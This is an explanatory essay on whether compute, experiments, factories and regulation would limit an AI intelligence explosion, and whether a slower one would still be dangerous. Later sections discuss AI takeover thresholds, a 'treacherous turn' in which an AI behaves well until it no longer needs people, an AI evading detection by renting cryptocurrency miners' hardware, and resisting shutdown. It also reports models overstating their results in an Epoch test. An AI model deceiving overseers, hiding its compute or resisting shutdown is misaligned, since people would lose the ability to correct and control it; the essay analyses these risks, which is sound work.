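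Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) used the company's own records to track the work researchers gave to agents. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

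A 46% success rate is impressive for a single task, but if a project needed five such tasks in a row and the outcomes were independent, agents would finish only about 2% of projects without help. For now, people have to supply the missing steps, so the figures suggest that human labour is a bottleneck. They are little evidence about whether compute is one, because an agent can fail at a coding task however many chips it has.

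Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the November charts show researchers' use of AI up about tenfold since July and the amount of code they changed up about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against the idea that AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's.

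A shortage of experimental compute would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of good ideas, and so would agents that write a lot of unnecessary code. Experiments might also have become larger, in which case counting them would hide an increase in research. Outsiders could distinguish these explanations only if OpenAI published how much compute each experiment used and how long researchers waited to get it.

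### Results from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind looked for acceleration in its own progress and found no significant change. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

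This is better evidence about acceleration than a count of lines of code, because it measures what the research achieved. It counts against the view that automating most coding is enough to start an intelligence explosion. It is weaker evidence about why progress stayed steady. Experiments may have been scarce, people may still have made the important decisions, or AI's help may only have offset the growing difficulty of research. The explanation for Argon suggests that compute matters, but it doesn't distinguish the chips used for experiments from those used to train the model.

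*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports on an interview published on 29 November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The remark need not contradict the October findings, since AI could be doing much of the work while progress continues at its usual pace, or the situation could have changed since then. Without an updated index, the October measurement is stronger evidence than the remark.

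*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether AI models could, on their own, invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models had no prior exposure to the human method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

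The models in this test had compute for experiments and still fell far short, so the quality of their research probably limited them more than compute did. But the test covers only one problem, and a leading company could afford far more than a few thousand dollars of experiments. The test is also weak evidence about an AI that could match the best human researchers. Such an AI would have better ideas than these models, and a shortage of chips for testing those ideas might become the main obstacle.

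### Better algorithms and the compute needed to find them

Both sides can find support in the same history, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He says algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in AI's capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

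These statements are consistent because a company can use a lot of compute to discover an algorithm that then lets it train models with little compute. Kaplan's account is strong evidence that a leading model does not need an ever larger training run, but it doesn't show that researchers could have found the algorithms with fewer experiments.

His figure makes the need for full-size experiments seem like less of an obstacle. The Colossus 2 data centre could perform 10^26 operations in less than a day at full speed, or perhaps two or three days in practice. If it did nothing else, it could run more than a hundred experiments of that size in a year. No company would use its chips this way, and Anthropic may not have so many in one place. But even if researchers had to test their best ideas at the scale of today's leading models, the largest companies could run many such tests. Computing power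 would limit research much more if AI researchers produced thousands of ideas that each needed a test of that size.

Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold annual gain supports Kaplan's view of algorithms. At that rate, software would become a thousand times as efficient in just under four years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that such figures include savings from better data as well as better algorithms. Estimates by other methods vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

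Companies were hiring more researchers and buying more chips throughout the period, so these rates don't show which input made the gains possible. Progress could have been fast and still limited by either one. If a company's algorithms kept improving just as quickly while its experimental compute stayed fixed, that would be strong evidence against a compute bottleneck. Leading companies have had little reason to run this test, because each has been adding chips as fast as it can get them.

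## Experiments, factories and institutions outside the computer

An AI company can test a new algorithm entirely within its data centre, but a biologist testing a drug has to grow cells, dose animals and follow patients, and an engineer who designs a better battery needs somebody to build it. Several of the best-known arguments against a sudden intelligence explosion rest on this difference.

Progress outside the computer faces three kinds of obstacle. Some knowledge has to come from experiments or observation because nobody has it yet. Machines and factories take time to build, and people have to change their habits and laws. Any of these could slow AI's effects, such as new medicines or lost jobs. They might not slow AI's capability, meaning what the systems can do, and only an obstacle to capability counts directly against an intelligence explosion inside a company.

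### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, quotes a scenario from people who looked forward to the singularity. In it, an AI takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours, solves protein folding a few hours later, and emails orders to online laboratories. Two days after that, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology.

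Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have written, because the answer isn't in the literature. Somebody has to do the experiments, and the slow metabolism of a cell determines how long they take. He thought that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Simulations can run faster than real cells, but researchers still have to check them against real ones.

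He accepted that AI would speed up science, and hoped the speedup would be significant. He therefore has a good argument against a technological revolution in two days, but we can't infer from it whether the revolution would take two years or two hundred.

The claim about physicists goes too far. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. For decades, physicists had the data but lacked the idea that explained it. But the theory also predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers first managed to test that prediction during an eclipse in 1919.

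Protein folding has a similarly mixed history. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. It did no experiments and could finish in hours what often took a laboratory months. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over the previous half-century.

Verdon told Manifold that no matter how smart a central entity is, it "has only so many samples from its environment", which sounds like Kelly's point. He was arguing against central control of AI, on the grounds that a free market explores many more ideas at once. The remark would be a weak argument against an intelligence explosion, because an AI can run as a million copies with different instruments and customers, and the copies can pool what they learn.

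In the same interview, Verdon described discovery in a way that leaves experiments out altogether. He said it depends on how many highly intelligent minds are working in parallel, each of which has strokes of genius at random. If N minds have an average of λ such insights a year each, the total is

discoveries per year = N · λ.

Under this formula, a thousand times as many AI minds would make discoveries a thousand times as fast. Verdon, the founder of e/acc, even suggested that nuclear fusion mainly needs much more applied intelligence, whereas Kelly used fusion as an example of something nobody could achieve in a day by thinking. On this point, Verdon is closer to the people who expect an intelligence explosion than to Kelly.

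### How much one observation can teach

Kelly assumed that a superintelligence would need a great deal of data. Yudkowsky thinks people learn only a tiny fraction of what their data could teach them, and wrote a short story to illustrate this.

*That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a world where people as intelligent as Einstein are common. The stars begin to flicker once a second, and each flicker is either bright or dim, so it carries one bit. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of another world. The next picture comes ten years later. By the third, physicists have worked out much of that world's physics, and people eventually learn to manipulate the aliens sending the pictures, who are not very intelligent. Between the start of the conversation and the first human-designed nanomachines in the aliens' world, half a billion years pass on Earth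 but only three days pass for the aliens.

The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. One extra bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. To pick out one of N equally likely possibilities therefore takes at least

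log₂ N bits.

Twenty bits are enough to distinguish a million possibilities, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A webcam records millions of bits a second, so the limit on how many possibilities its video could distinguish is extremely high. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, took him up on this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Newton's law says that two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force of

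F = Gm₁m₂ / r².

The gravitational force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze would push each apple several billion times as hard. A webcam would show both apples falling, not moving towards each other. An observer who had never heard of the Earth might sooner conclude that the camera was in an accelerating spaceship than that the apples attracted each other. To measure the force between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

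Titotal adds that more data doesn't help if it's the wrong data. Even an excellent camera records nothing useful in a dark room with the lens cap on. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain no theory of gravity.

Commenters replied that Yudkowsky had only said the AI would consider relativity, not that it would believe it. One argued that Einstein's equations might seem about as simple as Newton's to a mind that knew enough mathematics. This is a fair defence of the sentence about the apple, but on the scientific question the commenters in effect concede that a mind with several candidate theories and no way to choose between them still needs an experiment.

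It is hard to know in advance which data contain the answer. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within about 30 years, scientists were identifying chemical elements in stars by matching dark lines in starlight to the lines they had recorded when heating the same elements in laboratories. Existing records in biology and chemistry may well hold many discoveries of this kind. If so, a superintelligence would make a large jump at the start, then progress more slowly as it collected new observations.

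### Fewer and better experiments

If a project needs n rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes a time d, the total is at least

T = n · d.

A better mind can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of a million compounds blocks a certain protein, and a laboratory can test mixtures. Testing the compounds one by one might take a million tests. A chemist who tested half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, would need 20.

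The chemist could also number the compounds in binary and prepare 20 mixtures, putting a compound in the fifth mixture, for example, only if the fifth digit of its number is 1. The laboratory could then run all 20 tests at once, and the results would give the digits of the compound's number. If a test takes a month, the search takes one month instead of 20. Real searches are messier because compounds interfere with each other. But no such scheme can bring the time below one month, because the protein determines how long each test takes.

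Simulation can also reduce the number of tests. If one in a hundred candidate materials works, and a simulation narrows them to a group in which one in five works, a laboratory needs about five tests on average to find a good one instead of a hundred. In TWIML AI's *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026), Welling, who co-founded the materials company CuspAI, describes combining AI models, simulation and automated experiments. According to the programme's summary, this is dramatically accelerating the search for materials. This is a company's account of its own work, but the approach answers part of Kelly's objection, because researchers need to check the simulation against the real world but don't need to test every material it rejects.

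### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei holds a middle position. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator that illustrates the argument, lists the five factors that he thinks limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

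- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need new data that nobody can generate instantly.
- Some systems are inherently complex.
- People may resist, or may have to stay involved.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI severely at first, but he thinks it will later find ways around most of them, except the laws of physics. For example, an AI might design a faster experiment or help plan a laboratory that can run more experiments.

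He also gives a number, which few people on either side do. AI for Less Suffering quotes him as saying that powerful AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup. This would be like AI cutting a ten-year research programme from forty three-month rounds to four. The number is a guess, and a biologist could reasonably argue for a threefold or thirtyfold speedup instead. But anyone who says that experiments prevent rapid change should be willing to give a figure, and a tenfold speedup in medicine would be a very rapid change.

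Amodei was writing about the speed of science outside AI, so his list mostly covers limits on AI's effects, though the need for data could also limit AI's capability.

### Reed's case that AI has to learn on the job

Reed thinks it will. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that superintelligence in every other field would quickly follow. He calls what would follow a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improved itself against tests in an isolated data centre might score higher and higher without getting better at the work the tests were meant to represent. Reed argues in five steps:

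1. Nobody, human or machine, gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't solve this, because for most tasks there are no examples.
4. Simulations and artificial data don't solve it either.
5. So AI can become superintelligent at most tasks only by working throughout the economy and learning from the results.

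The internet is full of writing about how to do things, but Reed points out that it has few records of people doing them. Computer code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. There is no comparable archive of people raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. Reed asks how well AI would write code today if the internet had never existed, and suggests that AI has a similar lack of training data for most tasks.

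He has two reasons for distrusting simulations. The first is that AI researchers who don't understand a task can't tell whether they have simulated it properly. Even in programming, he says, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the well-known SWE-Bench test. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers, for example, may not know what they would pay for a new product until they see it in a shop.

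The Hayekian point is convincing about business and politics, where people's preferences matter, but much less so about batteries. The third step is also doubtful, because it assumes that skill at one thing carries over poorly to another. People did not evolve doing calculus or flying aeroplanes, but they can learn both. An AI with a similar general ability to learn could begin a task with no data on it and then catch up.

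Reed replies that evolution tested our ability to learn on a rich variety of real problems, while AI researchers confined to a data centre would have no such variety for comparing learning methods. But they would have mathematics, games, scientific records and a great deal of software. Whether these are varied enough is an empirical question that nobody has answered yet.

The isolation is also partly hypothetical, because AI companies already have customers in many industries and can, with permission, learn from the work those customers give them. Reed would say this is the slow process he predicts, and he may be right. He admits he wants his conclusion to be true and invites readers to discount it for that reason.

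If Reed is right, the need for practice slows the growth of AI's capabilities as well as their effects on the world, which makes his argument more relevant to an intelligence explosion than Kelly's. But his argument is weakest for AI research, where the work is mostly code and measurements and the experiments run on computers. It is compatible with an AI that rapidly becomes superhuman at programming and AI research but stays mediocre at running a company.

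### Robots that build robots

Whatever AI designs still has to be built. In what Forethought calls an "industrial explosion", the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, robots and factories produce more robots and factories, which then produce still more. Forethought expects this to start later than an intelligence explosion, because physical work is harder to automate, and to go more slowly, because building a factory takes longer than training a model. It divides the process into three stages.

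| Stage | What makes output grow | Forethought's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Better instructions and better-run firms | A single rise of about tenfold |
| Robots replace human workers | Robots and factories that make more of themselves | About a year for the first doubling |
| Very small machines | Machines that copy themselves as quickly as small animals do | Doublings in days or weeks at the fastest |

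In the first stage, AI would direct human workers as an excellent foreman might, without needing robots. Forethought multiplies a twofold gain from more productive workers, a threefold gain from better-run organisations and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, then rounds the result from twelve to ten.

Forethought puts the doubling time for robots at about a year. It starts with American manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to nearly half the worth of its buildings and machines. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce as much equipment as they contain. Better management by AI might make this two to four times as fast, while other adjustments make it slower. As a check, Forethought estimates how long a humanoid robot would have to work to pay for its own construction, and also gets about a year. Elsewhere it says the first doubling might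 take a few years.

Later doublings could be quicker, because production usually gets cheaper as an industry grows. Forethought judges that the doubling time would halve after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. It also estimates that sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots on Earth, which is a billion times as many as people have built so far, or about 30 doublings.

The next table shows how long those 30 doublings would take if no doubling can take less than six weeks, which is about the time a rat population takes to double in good conditions.

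| Growth in the number of robots that halves the doubling time | Years to a billionfold increase if the first doubling takes one year | If it takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 | 9 |
| 8-fold | 8 | 19 |
| 32-fold | 11 | 30 |
| Doubling time never falls | 30 | 90 |

The first few doublings take most of the time, because there are still few robots. The total time therefore depends much more on how well the first factories work than on how close machines could eventually come to reproducing as fast as rats.

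These figures deserve a lot of suspicion. A biscuit factory adds value but can't make machine tools. A robot needs motors, bearings and chips from many industries to make another robot, whereas a rat needs only food to make another rat. Forethought warns that the whole process could slow down if one kind of equipment failed to get cheaper. Costs in some chemical and energy industries have halved only after ten doublings of production, and at that rate the billionfold increase would take at least 17 years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

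Damon Binder, the physicist who estimated that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, told Forethought that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. He is probably right that industries can often use something else when a material runs short, though finding the substitute and building the plant to process it takes time. Binder also argued that competition would make it difficult for any country to hold back.

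The time construction takes mainly delays AI's effects. It slows gains in capability only when AI needs more hardware to improve, and Forethought expects the intelligence explosion to happen before that point. A company with too few robots could still improve its software, but that software could not quickly build factories around the world.

### Licences, unions and habits

Andreessen sees people and their rules as the main bottleneck. Fortune (2023) reported his view that lawyers would probably slow any rapid economic expansion. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), he said AI won't destroy all the jobs because "it's illegal to do that". Many jobs need a licence, and he thought doctors' licensing and teachers' unions could in effect outlaw AI health care and AI education. He presented this as a danger to progress.

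By April 2026 Andreessen had widened the argument. The description of *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* cites the "messy reality of 8 billion people" as the reason change will come later than both utopians and doomers expect. Summify's *Marc Andreessen introspects on Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw*, a machine-generated summary of the same interview, gives examples including hairdressers who need 900 hours of training, port workers who lobbied against automation, and schoolteachers opposed to AI.

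Andreessen has plenty of evidence that organised groups can delay a technology, but his own suggestions show that some of the delay is avoidable. He told Conversations with Tyler that the US Food and Drug Administration should use AI to evaluate new drugs, so that it could keep up if companies designed many more of them. That could shorten the agency's review of an application, but not the clinical trial that has to come first.

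Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the academic version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the work around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

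The comparison with electricity is a good guide to how hospitals, schools and banks will adopt AI, but a poor one for an AI company's own research department, which can start using a new model the day it is ready. The company doesn't need a licence to let the model write its code, and its staff are among the keenest users in the world. Most of the 8 billion people in Andreessen's argument would not be involved. Andreessen seems to accept this, since he counts self-improvement among the things that already work.

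Slow adoption can still slow AI research indirectly. When customers don't buy AI, there is less money for chips, and on Reed's account AI also misses out on experience it needs. A government could also regulate the research itself, for instance by requiring a company to get permission before it trains a larger model. Institutions could slow an explosion in these ways, but a sceptic has to argue for each one separately, because a teachers' union that keeps AI out of classrooms doesn't itself slow an experiment in a data centre.

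### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Two fields show how different the pace can be. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeros of a certain function, with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. It became perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and was proved with the help of AI 167 years later, in November 2026.

The proof required no physical experiments. Everything needed for it was in principle available to anyone with a pencil, and other mathematicians or a computer can check a proof step by step, so thinkism works in mathematics. The proof is strong evidence that human experts had not come close to what thinking alone can achieve, but we can infer little from it about problems whose answers depend on facts that nobody has observed.

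Breast cancer screening is one such problem. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

The trial began in 2021, and interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Measuring how many cancers the screening had missed took longer, because researchers had to wait for those cancers to appear before the women's next appointments. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but they are so rare that the difference could have been due to chance, even in a trial of this size. A more intelligent AI might have read the scans better, but it could not have shortened the follow-up.

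Rules set the pace of AI prescribing in Utah. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report by Becker's Hospital Review (2026), the state let an AI from the company Nolla Health begin prescribing acne treatments in October without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

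Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, so licensing is less of a barrier than Andreessen suggested in 2024. The stages of the acne pilot also depend on the number of patients rather than on dates, so a popular service could complete them quickly. But treating anything more serious than acne would need new permission, however good the AI had become.

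## Whether a limited or slow explosion would still be dangerous

AI could still become dangerous even if waiting for experiments, factories and licences slowed it down. Accelerationists who argue from physical limits conclude that growth will stop before it matters. For people worried about AI risk, what matters is whether AI could take control from governments, armies and companies and keep it. They reply that a limit on AI's ability protects people only if it lies below the level needed to do that, and that a delay protects people only if they use the time.

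Suppose AI has to improve a thousandfold to reach that threshold. That is about ten doublings, which would take ten months at one doubling a month or ten years at one a year. If good defences take five years to build, the slower pace leaves enough time as long as people start building them within the first five years.

The level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous can change. Better computer security and defenders with capable AI of their own would raise it, while giving AI control of weapons or power grids would lower it. Nobody has measured this threshold, so two people can agree about a physical limit and still disagree about whether it makes anyone safer.

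### A billion human-equivalents

Two LessWrong users disagreed about this in the comments on a post by Cannell, who argues that the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency conventional chips can reach. One of them, Yonadav, inferred that a runaway AI would need so much electricity that it could do only about as much thinking as a billion people until it expanded the world's energy supply. Yonadav compared this to the collective intelligence of human civilisation with much better coordination, and had previously expected a runaway AI to go far beyond that.

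The figure roughly follows from Cannell's assumptions. He put the brain's power at 10 watts and expected early human-level AI to be about a hundred times less energy-efficient, so each human-equivalent would need about a kilowatt. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, enough for 3.5 billion human-equivalents. The table compares this with smaller supplies of electricity, and with AI that needs only the 20 watts usually estimated for a brain.

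| Electricity supply | Human-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each | At 20 watts each |
|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt | 1 million | 50 million |
| AI chips in early 2025, at 0.2% of the world's electricity | 7 million | 350 million |
| A tenth of the world's electricity | 350 million | 17.5 billion |
| All of the world's electricity | 3.5 billion | 175 billion |

The other user replied that people would have lost control long before AI reached a billion human-equivalents. They compared SpaceX with an equally large group of high school students. Both groups burn about the same number of calories, but only SpaceX can build rockets, so energy use is a poor guide to what a group can do. Cannell answered that the groups differed mainly in knowledge and training, but he agreed that fewer, larger minds, trained on more experience than any human has, might have a strong advantage.

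A commenter on Cannell's post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argued that, under Cannell's own model, the output of a single power plant would probably be enough to disempower humanity. At 20 watts each, eight billion human brains use 160 gigawatts, less than 1% of the world's energy consumption. Another critic pointed out that Hitler and Stalin each took over a noticeable fraction of humanity with one brain.

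The critics are right that a limit of a billion artificial researchers gives little protection. The world has only around ten million human researchers, and AI chips already used enough electricity in early 2025 to run almost as many artificial ones, assuming each needs a kilowatt. But none of the critics calculated how many it would take to be dangerous. The world's human researchers could not simply take over the world if they wanted to, and Hitler and Stalin needed millions of people to obey them. A million copies of an AI would have an advantage because they might all pursue the same goal, but they would still need some way to turn their thinking into power.

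Yonadav accepted that the limit made little practical difference to the outcome. But he suggested that if a large jump in intelligence needs a lot of electricity, energy regulators might notice it in time, and a small secret project would struggle to surprise everyone. The other user agreed that energy companies could probably detect a supercomputer, but had never thought a secret project in a basement very likely.

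This kind of warning has become less useful since then, because companies now openly run data centres that use hundreds of megawatts. An AI could improve its software on those machines without using more electricity than it did while serving customers. Electricity meters are more likely to reveal an AI that has moved to hardware nobody expected it to use, but it might avoid detection even then by renting machines that cryptocurrency miners were already running.

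### How large an advantage has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI could gain a decisive advantage without coming near any physical limit. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that physical law permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people. They add that such minds would never need sleep and could copy themselves and share experiences.

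Their estimate of speed starts with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Transistors can switch at least a billion times a second, or ten million times as often. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that reproducing the effect of one signal between neurons takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. That leaves a speedup of

10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000.

They stress that this does not predict what fully simulating a neuron would take. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that needed many more than a thousand sequential steps.

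The calculation is a reasonable guide to what physics allows, but a faster mind also needs more power. If each thought takes the same energy, a mind that needs a kilowatt at human speed would need ten megawatts at 10,000 times that speed. A gigawatt could then run only a hundred such minds, instead of a million at human speed. But each of the hundred would do about 27 years of human-speed thinking a day, so people would still have very little time to respond despite the energy limit.

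If Anyone Builds It cites the Spanish conquistadors as evidence that modest advantages can be enough for one group to dominate another. Groups have repeatedly done so through somewhat better science, technology and planning, even though their brains were much the same as those of the people they dominated. An AI's advantages could be larger, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to compound.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population. The conquest is good evidence that a small group can defeat an empire without being enormously more intelligent, but weaker evidence that intelligence was the cause, since disease and political divisions contributed heavily to the defeat. An AI might also find human allies, but we can't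 infer from one conquest how many it would need. Better-equipped armies have also lost wars, as the United States did in Vietnam.

### Andreessen's "thermodynamic objection"

Andreessen offered a reason to think that the threshold is high. He discussed AI's dangers with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris (2023) in *Debating the Future of AI* on 28 June 2023. According to Summify's machine-generated summary of the same title, he raised a "thermodynamic objection" that people could unplug a hostile AI or disable it with an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics. He made a similar point on the Lex Fridman Podcast that month, asking where an evil AI would get its GPUs, according to TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, another machine-generated summary.

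The objection needs little from thermodynamics beyond the fact that computers use energy. In its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. A hostile AI needs a continuous supply of electricity, and new chips as its old ones wear out.
2. People control the power stations, data centres and chip factories.
3. They would notice the danger and cut off the supply in time.
4. The AI could not replace that supply before they acted.
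5. So people would win.

This argument doesn't require slow progress. An AI might become a brilliant researcher in a week and still depend on human electricians. The first two premises are strong, since a modern chip factory takes years to build and relies on suppliers in many countries. More generally, Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* describes AI as something people own and control like any other technology, and he said on The Jordan Harbinger Show that "machines are just machines" and that people decide what to do with them.

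The third premise is the weakest. People would have to recognise that the AI was hostile, find every copy and agree to shut them all down. An AI that understood its dependence on people would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed them. People worried about AI call this a "treacherous turn". The need for chips might then make a hostile AI wait longer before acting without making it less dangerous.

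Some of Andreessen's other views make shutdown look harder. According to Summify, he and Harris agreed that AI is too valuable and profitable for a voluntary halt to work. An actual attack might persuade people who ignored a hypothetical one, but a hospital or an army could still lose a great deal by switching off its AI first. TwinMind reports his view that nobody can control open-source AI without totalitarian measures. If he is right, shutting down a dangerous open-source model would be just as difficult.

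According to Summify, Harris replied that society may come to depend on AI for everything from health care to finance. Shutting it down might then be impossible, or might cause a collapse as bad as the danger it was meant to prevent. He also argued that AI could do harm without being hostile, just as people kill insects when they build houses.

The reply about dependence is a convincing warning, but its force depends on whether people have alternatives to any one AI system. In 2019 aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and air travel continued because airlines had other aircraft. A hospital that could switch to another company's AI, or go back to paper for a week, could likewise keep working with one model turned off. Dependence would be much more dangerous if every available system had the same flaw, or if nobody still knew how to do the work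 without AI.

Slow growth gives people more time to notice problems, but also more time to build AI into power grids, banks and armies. In an explosion lasting a few weeks, few institutions would have time to become dependent on the new systems, so it might be easier to survive without them.

### Correction, competition and defence

Accelerationists have a good argument that a delay would help. If AI improves over decades, people do not have to solve every problem before that process begins. Engineers made flying much safer by studying crashes, which was possible because each crash destroyed one aircraft and everyone else could learn from it. Slow growth makes similar lessons more likely with AI, because many systems would be able to attempt something harmful before they were able to succeed. People would learn a great deal from a few failed attempts, but they would get no such warning from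 an AI that waited until it could succeed.

Slow growth keeps competing developers' systems close in capability, so a single dangerous system would face rivals of nearly equal strength. This is a safeguard if the rivals have different goals and their owners can control them. But systems trained in similar ways may also fail in similar ways.

Andreessen argues for using AI to defend against people who misuse it. TwinMind cites two of his examples, vaccines that work against a broad range of diseases and AI that helps find terrorists. Defenders could have a large advantage if governments and companies controlled most of the world's computing power. But physical bottlenecks can slow defence more than attack, because a new vaccine needs clinical trials and factories, while an attacker doesn't wait for approval. So an accelerationist who expects trials to take years can't also count on a vaccine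 arriving within weeks.

According to TwinMind, Andreessen also complains that predictions of doom offer no testable hypothesis. This is a fair criticism of the user who was confident that control would be lost well before a billion human-equivalents. Someone who claims that there is a point of no return should say what AI could do at that point and why people couldn't stop it. Anyone who relies on a physical limit for safety should likewise show that the limit lies below that point.

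### Evidence about the threshold

People who think the threshold is low would need to name a level of ability and show that AI at that level could defeat defenders who have AI of their own. Researchers could safely test parts of this, for example by putting AI agents on an isolated network and measuring whether they can obtain computing power and keep it while skilled operators try to remove them. Success would not prove that an AI could overpower a country, but repeated failure by very capable agents would be good evidence against a low threshold.

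Accelerationists would need to estimate how capable AI will be when a scarce input stops its growth, and how long the shortage will last. If they rely on shutdown instead, they would need to show that it works. A company could switch off its best model for a day, without warning most of its staff, and record what stopped working. Governments could rehearse disconnecting a data centre to establish who has the authority to do it and how quickly they can act.

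Some of the evidence is not public. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell says he can't reveal everything that led him to consider a fast foom unlikely, because searching for such evidence is hard to distinguish from searching for a design for human-level AI. One of his critics likewise declined to explain a disagreement about how the brain learns, saying the information could be dangerous. Both may have good reasons for secrecy, but other people should give little weight to evidence they can't check.

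### Dangers without an explosion

Even if the limit were well below the threshold, people could still lose control of their future in other ways. One is the "intelligence curse", which Sam Harris discussed with Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (April 2026). StationLM's machine-generated summary, also titled *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), compares it to the resource curse, in which countries with valuable oil or minerals often end up with worse government.

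One argument that a slow explosion would still be dangerous is that most governments depend on their people's work. They tax wages, and they pay for schools and hospitals partly because educated and healthy people produce more. If AI produced most of a country's income, its government would have less reason to invest in its citizens, who would lose political power as their work became less valuable. This could happen without any AI rebelling or research speeding up, if AI became good and cheap enough to replace most workers, however long that took.

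The comparison with oil suggests this outcome is not inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one after becoming rich from them. Countries whose elections and tax systems still work when AI starts to replace workers may do better than others, and slower progress would give them longer to decide who should own the AI systems and share the income.
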